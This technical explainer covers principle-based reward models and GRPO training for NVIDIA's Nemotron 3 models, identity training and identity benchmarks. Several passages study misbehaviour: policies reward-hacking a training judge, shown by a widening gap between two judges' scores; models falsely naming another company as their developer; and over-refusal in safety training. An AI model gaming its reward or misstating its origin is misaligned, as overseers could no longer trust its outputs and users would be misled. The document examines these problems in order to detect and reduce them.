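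When two people grade the same responses against a draft principle, their disagreements usually show what the wording is missing. With the draft "The response is honest about its limitations", one person may fail a recipe because it mentions no limitations, while the other passes it because none are relevant. Adding "when the question requires current or private information" makes it clear that the recipe doesn't need to mention any. The responses both people agree on can then serve as a small answer key for checking the reward model.

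The developer next tests the reward model on minimal pairs, which are two responses that are identical except for the quality in the principle. For identity, the developer takes a good answer and replaces "Nemotron 3 Super" and "NVIDIA" with "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI". The reward model should strongly prefer the original. A second set of pairs differs only in irrelevant features, such as length or formatting, and the scores on the principle should barely change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea for training, with some altered examples that change what makes an answer good and others that change only surface features. With a pairwise GenRM, the developer should present every pair in both orders. On NVIDIA's scale, a ranking of 2 should become 5 when the responses swap places, since 2 and 5 are equally far from the middle.

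Ranking a minimal pair correctly doesn't show that the reward model is using the principle, because it might rank the better response higher without it, as the Bradley-Terry model did on most PrincipleBench items. The developer can check by reversing the principle ("The response must not name Nemotron 3 Super or NVIDIA") and having the reward model judge the same pairs again. The rankings should reverse. If they stay the same, the reward model is relying on its own preferences, and editing the principle will have little effect on training.

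A reward model may not prefer a harmful response even when the principle requires it. This is reassuring, but it also means that the developer has less control over the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers than the written principle suggests. Reversing a principle about a borderline matter, such as whether a refusal should include an explanation, therefore gives a more useful result than reversing a ban on weapons advice.

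The last test is a small training run, since a principle can work on existing responses but fail on those a policy learns to produce. *Rubric Dropout* describes a suitable procedure. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the policy's responses to prompts unlike those in training. The researchers track the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge does not. They also track the reward on the training prompts to check that the policy is still learning.

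A growing gap between the training judge's scores and the stronger judge's is a warning sign, whereas a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. If the training judge's score rises from 0.60 to 0.85 while the stronger judge's rises only from 0.55 to 0.56, the policy has learned to satisfy the training judge while barely improving by the stronger judge's standard. The developer should then read the responses on which the two judges disagree before changing the wording of the principles. People should also check a sample of the stronger judge's verdicts, because it makes mistakes too.

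The run should also include ordinary prompts to which the principle doesn't apply. If the policy starts introducing itself as Nemotron 3 Super before giving a soup recipe, the principle needs a condition that limits when it applies.

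## Turning the reward model's judgments into training for the policy

The policy learns from a single number per response, the reward, and does not receive the GenRM's written reasoning. How much of a principle it learns therefore depends on how the training program computes and compares these rewards.

### One training step

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with RLBFF, each step ran as follows:

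1. The training program draws 128 prompts. Each has a principle attached, taken from human comments on that prompt.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt. Its input contains the conversation but not the principle.
3. The GenRM judges each response by the principle, and the program computes the reward, log P(Yes) − log P(No).
4. GRPO compares the four rewards for each prompt and gives each response an advantage, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below.
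5. The program updates the policy's weights, making responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The program divided the 512 responses into four batches of 128 and updated the policy once on each batch before the policy wrote new responses. The whole run took 864 node-hours, compared with 512 node-hours for training the GenRM.

The policy's input leaves out the principle because users won't supply it either. If the policy could read "The response must identify the model as Nemotron 3 Super", it might learn to follow that sentence and still call itself ChatGPT whenever the sentence was missing. Without the principle, the policy can raise its reward only by giving the right name by default, and it has to learn this from the scores alone.

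This also means the policy has no information about which principle applies. If the program scored half of all cooking questions by "is brief" and the other half by "is detailed", the policy would learn the behaviour that earned the highest average reward across both. Questions about what the model is avoid this problem because nearly the same criterion applies to all of them.

### From scores to advantages

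GRPO comes from DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning, published in 2024. Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. As *Part I* (2025) explains, GRPO drops the critic and compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ)

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. The small constant δ prevents division by zero.

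Suppose the policy gives four answers to "Are you ChatGPT?" and the GenRM scores each one twice from 1 to 5, once on an identity principle and once on general helpfulness. The scores are made up for illustration.

| Answer | Identity score | Advantage | Helpfulness score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, I'm Nemotron 3 Super, a language model developed by NVIDIA. How can I help?" | 5 | 1.26 | 4 | 0 |
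| "No, I'm a model from NVIDIA." | 4 | 0.63 | 4 | 0 |
| "I'm an AI assistant, and I can help with writing and coding." | 2 | −0.63 | 4 | 0 |
| "Yes, I'm ChatGPT." | 1 | −1.26 | 4 | 0 |

The identity scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.58. The first answer scores 2 points above the mean, so its advantage is 2/1.58, or 1.26. The update makes the two answers that name NVIDIA more likely and the other two less likely. Under general helpfulness, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

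The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token (a word or part of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so if a response gives the correct name and then asks "How can I help?", the update reinforces both. If a false answer in the same group ended with the same question, its negative advantage would counteract the reinforcement of the question, and the remaining effect would mostly be on the name. A varied group therefore helps the update target what the principle is about.

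GRPO limits how far one set of responses can move the policy. For each token, it divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the policy that wrote the response. Once this ratio leaves a band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the token's advantage stops affecting the update. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, for example, a token in a good response that started at a probability of 0.50 would reach this limit at about 0.60. GRPO also usually adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the penalty doesn't change how responses in the group compare.

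### What a group of responses can teach

A group is useful only if its responses differ in the quality that the principle describes. If the policy calls itself ChatGPT in all four answers, they all get the same low score, and training on them doesn't move the policy towards the right name. If the policy gives the right name 5% of the time, a group of four contains at least one right answer in 19% of cases, and a group of 16 does in 56%. Larger groups help with rare behaviour, but if the policy almost never behaves as required, the developer first needs to fine-tune it on examples.

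Near-ties cause a different problem. Suppose three responses score 4 and the fourth scores 4.1 because of random variation in the GenRM's judgment. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.043, so the fourth response gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the best identity answer got for being right. The RLBFF reward formula avoids nearly all exact ties, but when the responses are equally good, the small differences that remain are noise, and GRPO scales them up as much as it would real differences in quality.

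*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that dividing by the standard deviation also biases training toward prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This can be useful for identity, because a rare lapse gets a strong correction, provided that the GenRM has judged it correctly. If 15 answers score 5 and one false answer scores 1, the false answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get 0.26 each. With eight right and eight wrong, the advantages would be 1 and −1.

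*OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate varies with the convention for calculating the standard deviation. The example above divides the sum of the squared differences by four, the number of responses. Some programs divide by three instead, which would reduce the advantages of 1.26 and 0.63 to 1.10 and 0.55.

Wang and colleagues also argue that their reward formula changes which responses GRPO reinforces. Suppose five good responses have "Yes" probabilities of 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. If these probabilities were the rewards, the middle response would equal the average and get an advantage of zero. Under the log formula, the average reward is 3.18 and the middle response gets 2.94, so it falls below the average along with the two weaker ones. Training then concentrates on the best few responses. If all five responses are bad, with probabilities from 0.01 to 0.09, the middle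 response is instead above the average, and training moves the policy away from the worst responses and towards a wider range of others. The researchers believe this may help training, but they only simulated how the formula distributes weight and did not test whether it produces a better policy.

### From pairs to individual rewards

GRPO needs one reward per response, but NVIDIA's GenRMs for the Nemotron 3 models judge two responses at a time. Comparing every pair of responses and averaging the results takes a lot of compute, because n responses need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 120 for a group of 16.

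In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA instead arranged the responses in a circle. The GenRM compares the first response with the second, the second with the third, and so on, until it compares the last with the first. Sixteen responses then need only 16 comparisons, so a step with 128 prompts needs 2,048 comparisons instead of 15,360.

Each response takes part in two comparisons, and its base reward is the average of the two scores it receives. The four answers about ChatGPT could get their identity scores like this:

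| Comparison | Score of the first answer shown | Score of the second answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super, then "a model from NVIDIA" | 5 | 4 |
| "A model from NVIDIA", then "an AI assistant" | 4 | 2 |
| "An AI assistant", then ChatGPT | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, then Nemotron 3 Super | 1 | 5 |

The averages are 5, 4, 2 and 1.

If the GenRM gives both responses the same score, the program uses the ranking to separate them. The ranking runs from 1 to 6, so its midpoint is 3.5:

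- new score of the first response = old score + (3.5 − ranking)
- new score of the second response = old score + (ranking − 3.5)

For example, if two responses both score 4 and the ranking is 3, slightly in favour of the first, their adjusted scores are 4.5 and 3.5. If the GenRM gave the same scores but a ranking of 1, which contradicts them, the adjusted scores would be 6.5 and 1.5. The top score is normally 5, so an inconsistent judgment like this could affect the rewards more than a consistent one.

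The circle also reduces position bias, because each response appears once in first place and once in second. Suppose all four responses score 4 for general helpfulness and the GenRM always slightly favours the first one in each pair. Each response then gets 4.5 in one comparison and 3.5 in the other, so the bias cancels and the average is 4. Random preferences may not cancel within a group. If one response happens to win both its comparisons and another loses both, their averages are 4.5 and 3.5, and GRPO gives them advantages of 1.41 and −1.41. These random advantages should largely cancel over many groups, but they make training noisier.

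Unlike comparing every pair, the circle compares each response with only two neighbours, so a response between two poor ones may look better than it would between two good ones. The GenRM's individual scores limit this effect if it applies the 1-to-5 scale consistently.

A reward model that scores each response separately avoids the problem. *IRPM* reports that its model, which works this way, trained better policies than pairwise GenRMs did and used much less compute. But that saving assumes that a pairwise GenRM compares every pair. The saving is much smaller against NVIDIA's circle of comparisons, because both methods need 16 judgments for 16 responses and differ only in whether the GenRM reads one response or two per judgment.

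### Controlling length

Nano's responses quickly grew longer when NVIDIA trained it on the base rewards alone, mostly because Nano wrote more reasoning before its answer. The GenRM judges only the answer, so the extra reasoning wasn't earning rewards by making the judged text longer. NVIDIA compares the growth to mathematics training, where models reason for longer because it earns them better rewards. But most chat prompts don't need much reasoning, so NVIDIA wanted to reduce it.

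GRPO itself may have contributed. *OR Else* cites work on a variant called Dr. GRPO, which found that standard GRPO can favour longer responses. It averages the loss over each response's tokens, so a long bad response gets a weaker penalty per token than a short bad one.

NVIDIA's length adjustment compares each response with the others in its group:

weight = 1 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

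The shortest response in the group gets a weight of 1 and the longest gets 0. The program subtracts the group's average from each weight, so that the adjustments add up to zero, and multiplies the result by 0.5. It does this separately for the reasoning and the answer, then adds both adjustments to the base reward.

A separate conciseness bonus adds 0.5 to the reward of the response with the shortest reasoning and 0.5 to that of the one with the shortest answer. A response gets a bonus only if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile, so that the policy doesn't learn to write short, poor answers.

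The table applies both rules to the four answers about ChatGPT. It counts words and leaves out the reasoning.

| Answer | Words | Length adjustment | Reward, identity principle | Reward, general helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 15 | −0.25 | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| "A model from NVIDIA" | 6 | +0.125 | 4.125 | 4.125 |
| "An AI assistant" | 12 | −0.125 | 1.875 | 3.875 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | +0.25 | 1.25 | 4.75 |

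The adjustment barely matters under the identity principle. The order of the answers stays the same, and the false answer gets no bonus because its base reward is the lowest in the group.

Under the general helpfulness principle, the false answer gets the highest reward. All four base rewards tie at 4, so all four answers count as top quality, and the false answer gets the bonus because it is the shortest. Its advantage is 1.62, larger than the 1.26 that the best true answer got under the identity principle. An exact tie is an extreme case, but it shows that when the GenRM gives the answers the same score, secondary rules determine what the policy learns. A principle that produces clearly different scores prevents this.

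The adjustment can also outweigh small differences in quality. A response with both the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer gains a full point over one with the longest of both, which is equal to one point of helpfulness. The gain doesn't depend on how much the lengths differ. If the answers in a group are 100 and 101 words long, the shorter one still gains half a point over the longer one.

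NVIDIA reports that Nano's verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. After this RLHF stage, Nano went through a second round of training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

### The recipe for Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, a guide to Super's reinforcement learning, divides the process into three main parts. The first is multi-environment training, which covers 21 kinds of task together, including chat, safety, mathematics and code. The second is training on software engineering, and the third is RLHF. The GenRM supplied rewards in the first and third parts.

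| Setting | Multi-environment training | Final RLHF stage |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with eight GPUs | 109 | 72 |
| Prompts per step | 256 | 128 |
| Responses per prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Responses per step | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Maximum length in tokens | about 65,000 | about 49,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
| KL penalty (β) | 0 | 0.0001 |

Because GRPO compares rewards only within a group, coding tasks scored 0 or 1 can share an update with tasks the GenRM scores from 1 to 5. Training on all the tasks together also protects existing skills. NVIDIA found that training on one kind of task at a time made performance on others severely worse.

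The final RLHF stage carries some of that risk because it concentrates on chat. Its learning rate is a third of the rate in multi-environment training, and it is the only stage with a KL penalty. NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)* calls the penalty critical for keeping the abilities learned earlier. The penalty coefficient is only 0.0001, though, while Wang and colleagues found 0.01 to be the better of two values for Qwen3-32B.

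The GenRM is best described as the main source of reward in this stage. *RLHF (Stage 3)* calls it the only source, but also lists a task that scores whether the policy calls software tools correctly. That task would make sense as another way to protect earlier skills.

A later NVIDIA guide, also titled *Nemotron 3 Super*, describes the last stage as RLHF with a length penalty to reduce verbosity. It lists 100 machines for this stage, assuming H100 GPUs, while the earlier count of 72 is for the newer B200s.

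In all these stages, some GPUs generate responses while others update the policy. The policy's weights can change while a response is being generated, so one response may contain tokens from two versions of the policy. To limit this mismatch, NVIDIA keeps the GPUs that generate responses at most one update behind the latest policy.

Developers can use the published recipe with their own data, but they can't use it to reproduce Super because NVIDIA has released only part of the training data. For other models, NVIDIA's *rl/nemo_rl/rlhf* provides a general version of the recipe, with eight responses per prompt by default. If the policy starts to exploit the reward model, the guide recommends a higher KL penalty, a lower learning rate or a cap on rewards.

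### The chat teacher of Nemotron 3 Ultra

With Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA moved much of this work into separate models. It first trained Ultra on many tasks together, as it had Super. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the company's guide to the process, lists the GenRM among the judges for this stage. NVIDIA also penalised long answers during the stage, with a coefficient of 0.25 for the first 128 steps and 0.08 for about 50 more. It then trained several copies of the resulting model as specialist "teachers", each for an area such as chat, reasoning or software engineering.

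The chat teacher's rewards come only from the GenRM's comparisons. Each step uses 128 prompts with 16 responses each, as in Super's final stage, but the learning rate is 2.5 times as high. This may be less risky than it would have been for Super, because the teacher only has to be good at chat and other teachers preserve the remaining skills. By default, training uses 80 machines with four GPUs each. Of these, 32 update the policy, 28 generate responses and 20, a quarter of the total, run the judging environment.

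NVIDIA trained the chat teacher in several rounds of RLHF. After each round, the company tested the teacher on internal chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and collected prompts aimed at them. It could then change the principles for the next round while keeping the same GenRM.

For example, if the teacher presents typical temperatures as today's forecast, the developer can collect questions that need live information and attach the weather example's principle about real-time data. In the next round, the GenRM gives higher scores to answers that state the limitation, so the teacher learns to state it.

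Developers still have to retrain the teacher itself after every change. Deleting a principle doesn't remove the behaviour it produced, so if they regret adding one, they may need to add another to reverse its effects.

The final model learns the chat teacher's behaviour through training on its own responses to chat prompts. For each token in a response, the training program compares the probability the teacher gives it with the probability the final model gives it. Training makes the final model more likely to choose tokens that the teacher gives a higher probability than it does. The other teachers are used in the same way for prompts in their own areas.

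NVIDIA did this transfer twice, retraining some of the teachers from the improved model in between. The public guide reproduces only one representative pass, because the company has not released the teachers or the intermediate models. So outside researchers can't compare the chat teacher with the final model to see how much of the behaviour trained with principles remained after the transfer.

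## Training a model to say what it is and who made it

A language model can't look up its own name. Unless the system prompt (the instructions a business places before the conversation) contains the name, the model gives whichever answer its training made most likely, which may be the name of another company's model.

### Why models give the wrong name

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes several forms of identity confusion. A model may call itself by another model's name, claim a connection with a company that had no part in building it, or claim an ability that only another model has. It may also send a user to another service's documentation, which typically happens when its training text often mentions popular services. Wrong names could have the same cause. Web pages discuss ChatGPT far more than most other assistants, so a model that has learned how chatbots introduce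 themselves may have learned ChatGPT's introduction.

However, older web text contains few first-person statements by chatbots. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compares phrases in two large collections of pretraining text, the Pile and Dolma, with phrases in post-training data. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. "I am an AI" occurs in both collections, but it is at least 700 times as frequent in the post-training data. This suggests that models learn to talk about themselves mainly in post-training. The counts are less informative about current models, because the Pile predates ChatGPT and newer web text probably contains many more copied chatbot replies.

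A model can learn a wrong name more directly from post-training data, which often comes from other companies' models. If a chat dataset includes the reply "I'm Qwen, developed by Alibaba", fine-tuning on it makes that reply more likely. NVIDIA's models face this risk. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the company refreshed its chat data for the successor to Nemotron 3 Super with responses from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. A developer can delete replies that contain a rival's name, but a filter that only searches for names would miss "My developers are based in Hangzhou".

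### How often models misidentify themselves

The name a model gives can have practical consequences. In one test, a user has forgotten which model they are talking to and needs to find the right website to manage a subscription. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, used this prompt and others to ask 16 models about their identity indirectly. Nine prompts were text only and three included an image. Each model had ten conversations per prompt, so models that can't read images had 90 conversations and the others had 120.

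If a model avoided the question, another language model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. A judge model then compared the conversation with a short list of facts, such as the model's name, its developer and the developer's country. It recorded whether the model had identified itself correctly, made a false claim directly, made one indirectly through hedging or role play, or given no clear identity.

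MiniMax-M2.5 did worst, making direct false claims in 82% of conversations, or 96% counting indirect claims. The rates for Qwen3.5-Plus were 74% and 92%, and those for Step-3.5-Flash were 66% and 81%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B had rates close to zero.

These rates don't show how often the models would fail a plain question, because several prompts invite the model to invent something. One describes a museum exhibit about the model 50 years from now and asks it to complete the sentence "This creation was developed by". Krishna and Jain expect most models to do adequately when asked directly. Their judge also did not consistently separate direct claims from indirect ones, and no human labelled the full set of conversations.

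Comparing versions of the same model is more informative, because the questions stayed the same. Kimi's rate of direct false claims fell from 61% for K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and Qwen's fell from 74% for 3.5-Plus to 14% for 3.6-Plus. The researchers suggest that better identity training could explain these drops, but they did not know what the developers had changed.

The study is weaker evidence about causes. Models that claimed a false origin mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Krishna and Jain suspect that the models learned this from training on those companies' outputs, a practice called distillation, though they describe their evidence as correlational. Web text about AI also mentions these companies often, so training on it could produce the same pattern. To tell the two causes apart, a developer would need to train the same model with and without the other companies' outputs.

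### NVIDIA's identity dataset

NVIDIA released identity questions it used in training as Nemotron-RL-Identity-Following-v1. The dataset, created in March 2026, has 21,660 entries. People wrote the initial questions, from which NVIDIA generated a larger set about which company made the model and its official name and version. Each entry contains a user's question and a principle for the GenRM, but no system prompt or model answer.

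The dataset is multilingual and has only ten distinct principles, with about 2,200 entries for each. The principles appear to differ mainly in the language they require. There are fewer than 21,660 distinct questions, because some repeat word for word and others differ only in the model they name. For example, the German entries include questions about whether the model was trained from GPT-2 and whether it was trained from GPT-4.

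The German entries go well beyond "Are you ChatGPT?" The table gives examples in translation.

| What the question tests | Example | Correct short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Are you OpenAI's ChatGPT?" | No |
| Descent | "Are you GPT-2 with updated weights?" | No |
| Developer | "Is your creator OpenAI or another organisation?" | Another organisation |
| Reversed wording | "Is GPT-3 the name of another AI, not you?" | Yes |
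| Training material | "Do your training data and model weights come from OpenAI?" | The weights don't, but some of the data does |
| Influence | "Did GPT-4 have an influence on your design?" | Depends on what NVIDIA's designers drew on |

All these questions have the same principle, with two criteria. The model must say that it is Nemotron 3 Super or a model that NVIDIA's researchers trained or developed, and it must respond in German.

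### What the principle settles

The principle gives the GenRM the one fact it can't work out from the conversation, which is the model's correct name. That name stays the same however the user asks, so an answer to a question about GPT-2's descendants has to meet the same standard as an answer to "Who are you?" When NVIDIA releases a new model, it can replace the name in ten short texts and reuse the questions. The company reports using updated data on identity and capabilities for Nemotron 3.5 Super.

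The language criterion addresses answers that give the correct name but in the wrong language. A policy whose identity examples were mostly in English might answer a German question in English. Without the criterion, the GenRM would have no stated reason to mark that answer down.

### What it leaves open

The principle requires a correct statement but doesn't forbid adding a false one. "I'm Nemotron 3 Super, a version of GPT-4" meets the first criterion as written. So does "I'm Nemotron 3 Nano, from NVIDIA", because naming the developer is enough. A good GenRM may still mark both answers down, but it is instructed to judge only by the listed criteria.

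The principle also doesn't require the response to answer the question. Most of the German questions call for "No", so a policy could learn to begin every answer with "No, I'm Nemotron 3 Super". That opening is wrong when the question is whether GPT-3 is the name of another AI, but the response still contains the required name.

The question about training data is harder. NVIDIA reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b generated about 2% of the examples used to fine-tune Nemotron 3 Super. Answering "No, NVIDIA developed me" would satisfy the principle but mislead the user. Neither the GenRM nor the policy can get gpt-oss-120b's role from the principle, which doesn't include it, so training could teach the policy to deny that role.

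When an answer meets only one criterion, the GenRM has to weigh the two criteria against each other. For example, "I'm Nemotron 3 Super" gives the right name but is in English instead of German, while "Ja, ich bin ChatGPT" is in German but gives the wrong name. The instruction calls for an overall judgment but doesn't rank the criteria.

For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA later replaced the GenRM's overall score with the mean of the scores on the separate criteria. If the English answer scores 5 for its name and 1 for its language, and the German one scores 1 and 5, both average 3. A mean is easier to predict than an overall judgment, but here it gives a true statement and a false one the same score. Doubling the weight of the name would give the true English answer 3.67 and the false German one 2.33.

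As the cover letter example showed, the principle also doesn't cover tone or any other request in the message. It doesn't address personas either. Suppose an airline runs Nemotron 3 Super under the name Skye and asks it not to discuss the airline's suppliers. If a user asks, "Who are you?", the principle would reward naming NVIDIA, but the airline would want "I'm Skye, the airline's AI assistant." Since the entries have no system prompts, the policy gets no practice in telling when to name NVIDIA and when to keep to a persona.

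Finally, a policy may apply its identity training too broadly. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had 220 prompts about its identity among roughly 940,000 training examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that these were enough to make Tülu 3 sometimes say that Ai2 had made other developers' models. NVIDIA's principle could create a similar habit, because it rewards naming NVIDIA in reply to thousands of questions that mention OpenAI. Adding questions such as "Who developed GPT-4?", with a principle that requires the answer "OpenAI", would discourage this.

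### A better set of principles

A revised version could begin with the facts: the model is Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA developed it, and other companies' models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, generated some of its training examples. The criteria could then read:

1. The response answers the user's question correctly and makes no claim about the model's origin that contradicts these facts. A false claim fails the response even if the response also gives the right name.
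2. If the user asks what the model is or who made it, the response names Nemotron 3 Super and NVIDIA, unless the system prompt assigns another persona.
3. If the system prompt assigns a persona, the response may use that name and decline to identify the underlying model. It does not deny being an AI or attribute the underlying model to another company.
4. The response is in the language of the user's message, unless the user asks for another.
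5. The response is polite and deals with any other request in the message.

The judging instruction should rank the first criterion above all others, and the second and third above language and tone. Krishna and Jain gave their judge a similar rule, under which one direct false claim outweighs a correct one in the same conversation.

The persona criterion is a policy choice. A developer that wants every user to know which model they are using could require disclosure, but would lose some business customers. Either way, the training prompts need to include system prompts with personas, and the GenRM needs to receive those system prompts. Otherwise it can't determine whether the name in "I'm Skye" is authorised or invented.

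These criteria still can't supply facts that nobody has written down. If a user asks whether GPT-4 influenced the model's design, the best answer may be that the model doesn't know. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes training one of the specialist teachers to abstain when it is uncertain, and NVIDIA mixed this training into the RLHF of Nemotron 3.5 Super's alignment teacher. A developer could apply the method to questions about the model's own history.

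### How Reflection AI trained Beam's identity

Reflection AI, a US developer of open models, set two rules that its model Beam should follow without exception, one on identity and one on safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), no message from a business or user should override either rule. The identity rule requires Beam to keep its core identity as an AI assistant, which is broader than giving the right name. The company cites research in which departures from the assistant persona predicted misaligned behaviour.

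Reflection used two stages to train a specialist "alignment teacher" to say what it is and who made it. The first stage was fine-tuning on handwritten and synthetic example conversations. Half had Beam's system prompt, and the other half had a generic one beginning "You are a helpful assistant". The generic prompt matters because many businesses will replace Beam's prompt with their own. If every example had included Beam's prompt, the teacher might have learned to give the right name only when that prompt was present.

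These examples made up 0.48% of the conversations in the fine-tuning mixture but only 0.01% of the tokens, since identity answers are short. Reflection then used reinforcement learning on realistic questions about identity and on adversarial prompts designed to change it. A judge model scored the answers because it could handle nuance and negation. A simple search for "Beam" would accept "I'm not Beam", and a search for "ChatGPT" would reject "No, I'm not ChatGPT".

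The report also contains a formula that helps explain why Reflection began with examples. It describes how quickly reinforcement learning spreads a behaviour:

rate of change in log-odds ≈ 2 · κη · g · π · (1 − π)

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and g is how much better those responses score than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group. The constant κη depends on the training recipe. Suppose the behaviour is giving the right name, and g stays constant. If the right name appears in half the responses, π(1 − π) is 0.25. If it appears in 5% of them, the product is 0.0475, so learning is about five times slower. At 0.1%, it is 250 times slower. A few hundred examples that raise the starting share can therefore greatly reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed.

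Reflection tested a related formula for rewards on 318 training runs, after fitting the constant on only one. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the best of several attempts. The test covered rewards for several kinds of behaviour, so it supports the general method more than any specific prediction about identity.

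Identity also includes what a model can do. When Reflection prepared example conversations for Beam, it looked for requests that needed live data or unavailable tools, and removed answers that contained guesses instead of an acknowledgement of the limitation. NVIDIA's weather principle is meant to encourage the same behaviour through the reward.

After training the alignment teacher, Reflection combined it with a second teacher that specialised in coding and reasoning. Reflection first trained the final model on example conversations from both teachers, including those about identity. The model then learned from the teachers directly, much as Nemotron 3 Ultra did, with only the alignment teacher supervising identity prompts. This leaves some doubt about identity questions that come up during coding work. When Reflection mixed the two kinds of prompt, reasoning held up well, but the models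 sometimes needed strong cues to show behaviour learned from the alignment teacher. The tests didn't cover identity, so a developer should check whether Beam still gives the right name late in a long debugging session.

| | NVIDIA's released identity data | Reflection's identity training |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Name or developer, in the required language | Name, developer and the role of AI assistant |
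| System prompts | None | Beam's own and a generic one in the example conversations |
| Questions | Mostly direct questions about name and origin | Realistic questions and attempts to change the identity |
| Source of the reward | GenRM with a written principle | Judge model |

Reflection reports results for abilities including coding, mathematics, tool use, factual accuracy and instruction following, but its alignment results include no separate score for identity. Reflection's approach covers more situations than NVIDIA's released data, but there is no published evidence that Beam identifies itself more reliably.

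### Do the principles improve identity answers?

No developer appears to have published an ablation that removes the principles from training to measure their effect on identity answers. NVIDIA says the principles let it guide Nemotron 3 Super on identity, but it hasn't reported an identity score. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it measured the improvement from this stage on an internal chat benchmark, which doesn't score identity separately.

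Asking the released Nemotron 3 Super for its name wouldn't show whether the GenRM taught it the answer either. The model could have learned it from fine-tuning examples instead, as Tülu 3 learned its origin from a small set of training prompts.

An informative experiment would start three training runs from the same model. The first would use the identity questions with NVIDIA's principle, the second would use the same questions with a general helpfulness principle, and the third would leave the questions out. Comparing the first two would show what NVIDIA's principle adds. If one of the resulting models made mistakes in 5% of its answers and another in 2%, the researchers would need about 600 independent answers from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

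The test should include long conversations, personas, languages missing from the training data, and questions about who made other models. Without the questions about other models, a policy that attributes every model to NVIDIA would get a perfect score.

### Character and claims about inner life

Developers also use "identity" more broadly, to mean a model's character and how it describes its own nature. Reflection trained Beam to present itself as "a helpful AI assistant trained by Reflection", which combines both senses. Reflection knows whether it trained Beam, but whether Beam is helpful depends on how it behaves, so other training can make that part of the description true.

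A principle about character can therefore go wrong by rewarding only the description. Rewarding "The response states that the model is patient" trains the policy to call itself patient, while rewarding "The response explains the step again without criticising the user" trains it to behave patiently, which testers can check. A developer who wants the self-description to be accurate should train the behaviour first and then measure it.

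A model's claims about its inner life can't be checked in the same way. A developer could write the principle "The response must state that the model has no feelings" or "The response must state that the model enjoys helping people". A GenRM could apply either one, because it only checks whether the response contains the statement. Training would then teach the model to make whichever claim the developer chose, whether or not it is true.

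A model's trained answer about its feelings is poor evidence of whether it has them. Suppose training makes a model deny having feelings 99% of the time, whether or not it has them. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.99/0.99, or 1, so the denial should not change anyone's estimate. The same is true of a trained claim to enjoy helping.

A model's statements about who made it come from the same kind of training. A policy rewarded for calling itself ChatGPT would do so regardless of who built it. The statement "NVIDIA developed me" is trustworthy because NVIDIA knows independently that it built the model and wrote the principle to match. No developer has comparable knowledge of whether its model has feelings.

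Phrase counts are also a reason for some caution when a model denies having feelings. According to *Who Put the I in AI?*, "I don't have time" appears 96 times as often as "I don't have feelings" in the Pile, and 125 times as often in Dolma. The stock phrases assistants use to describe themselves are concentrated in post-training data. A model that begins "As an AI language model" and then denies having feelings may be repeating a formula it learned there. The counts can't show what caused a particular answer, but they make it risky to treat the answer as a report of something the model has observed about itself.

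The right principle therefore depends on who can know the answer.

| Claim | What could show whether it is true | What a principle can reasonably require |
|---|---|---|
| "NVIDIA developed me" | NVIDIA's records | State it when asked |
| "I can't see today's weather" | The tools available in this conversation | State it unless a tool provides the data |
| "I'm careful with medical questions" | Tests of the model's behaviour | Describe only behaviour that tests support |
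| "I have no feelings" | No agreed test | Describe the question as unsettled and claim neither answer |

The last row is also a trained response, so it provides no evidence about the model's inner life. Its advantage is that it leaves the question open. The same caution applies to statements about motives. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a single general principle, the largest models expressed no interest in power, which shows what they had learned to say. To find out whether they would seek power, researchers would need to test what they do when they have the opportunity.

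## Training for safe responses without needless refusals

Safety training has to teach a chatbot to refuse requests that would help someone do serious harm, answer harmless requests, and respond with care when the user may be at risk. Developers can easily cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses more often also gives fewer harmful answers.

Unlike identity, safety needs several principles, since a response that suits one request can be wrong for another.

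### Why "be safe" fails as a principle

| Request | A poor response that still meets "be safe" | A more specific principle |
|---|---|---|
| "Help me plan a burglary at my neighbour's house." | A long lecture about crime | The response declines in a sentence or two, without insulting or lecturing the user. |
| "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?" | "I can't help with killing." | The response explains how to stop the process and does not refuse or warn about violence. |
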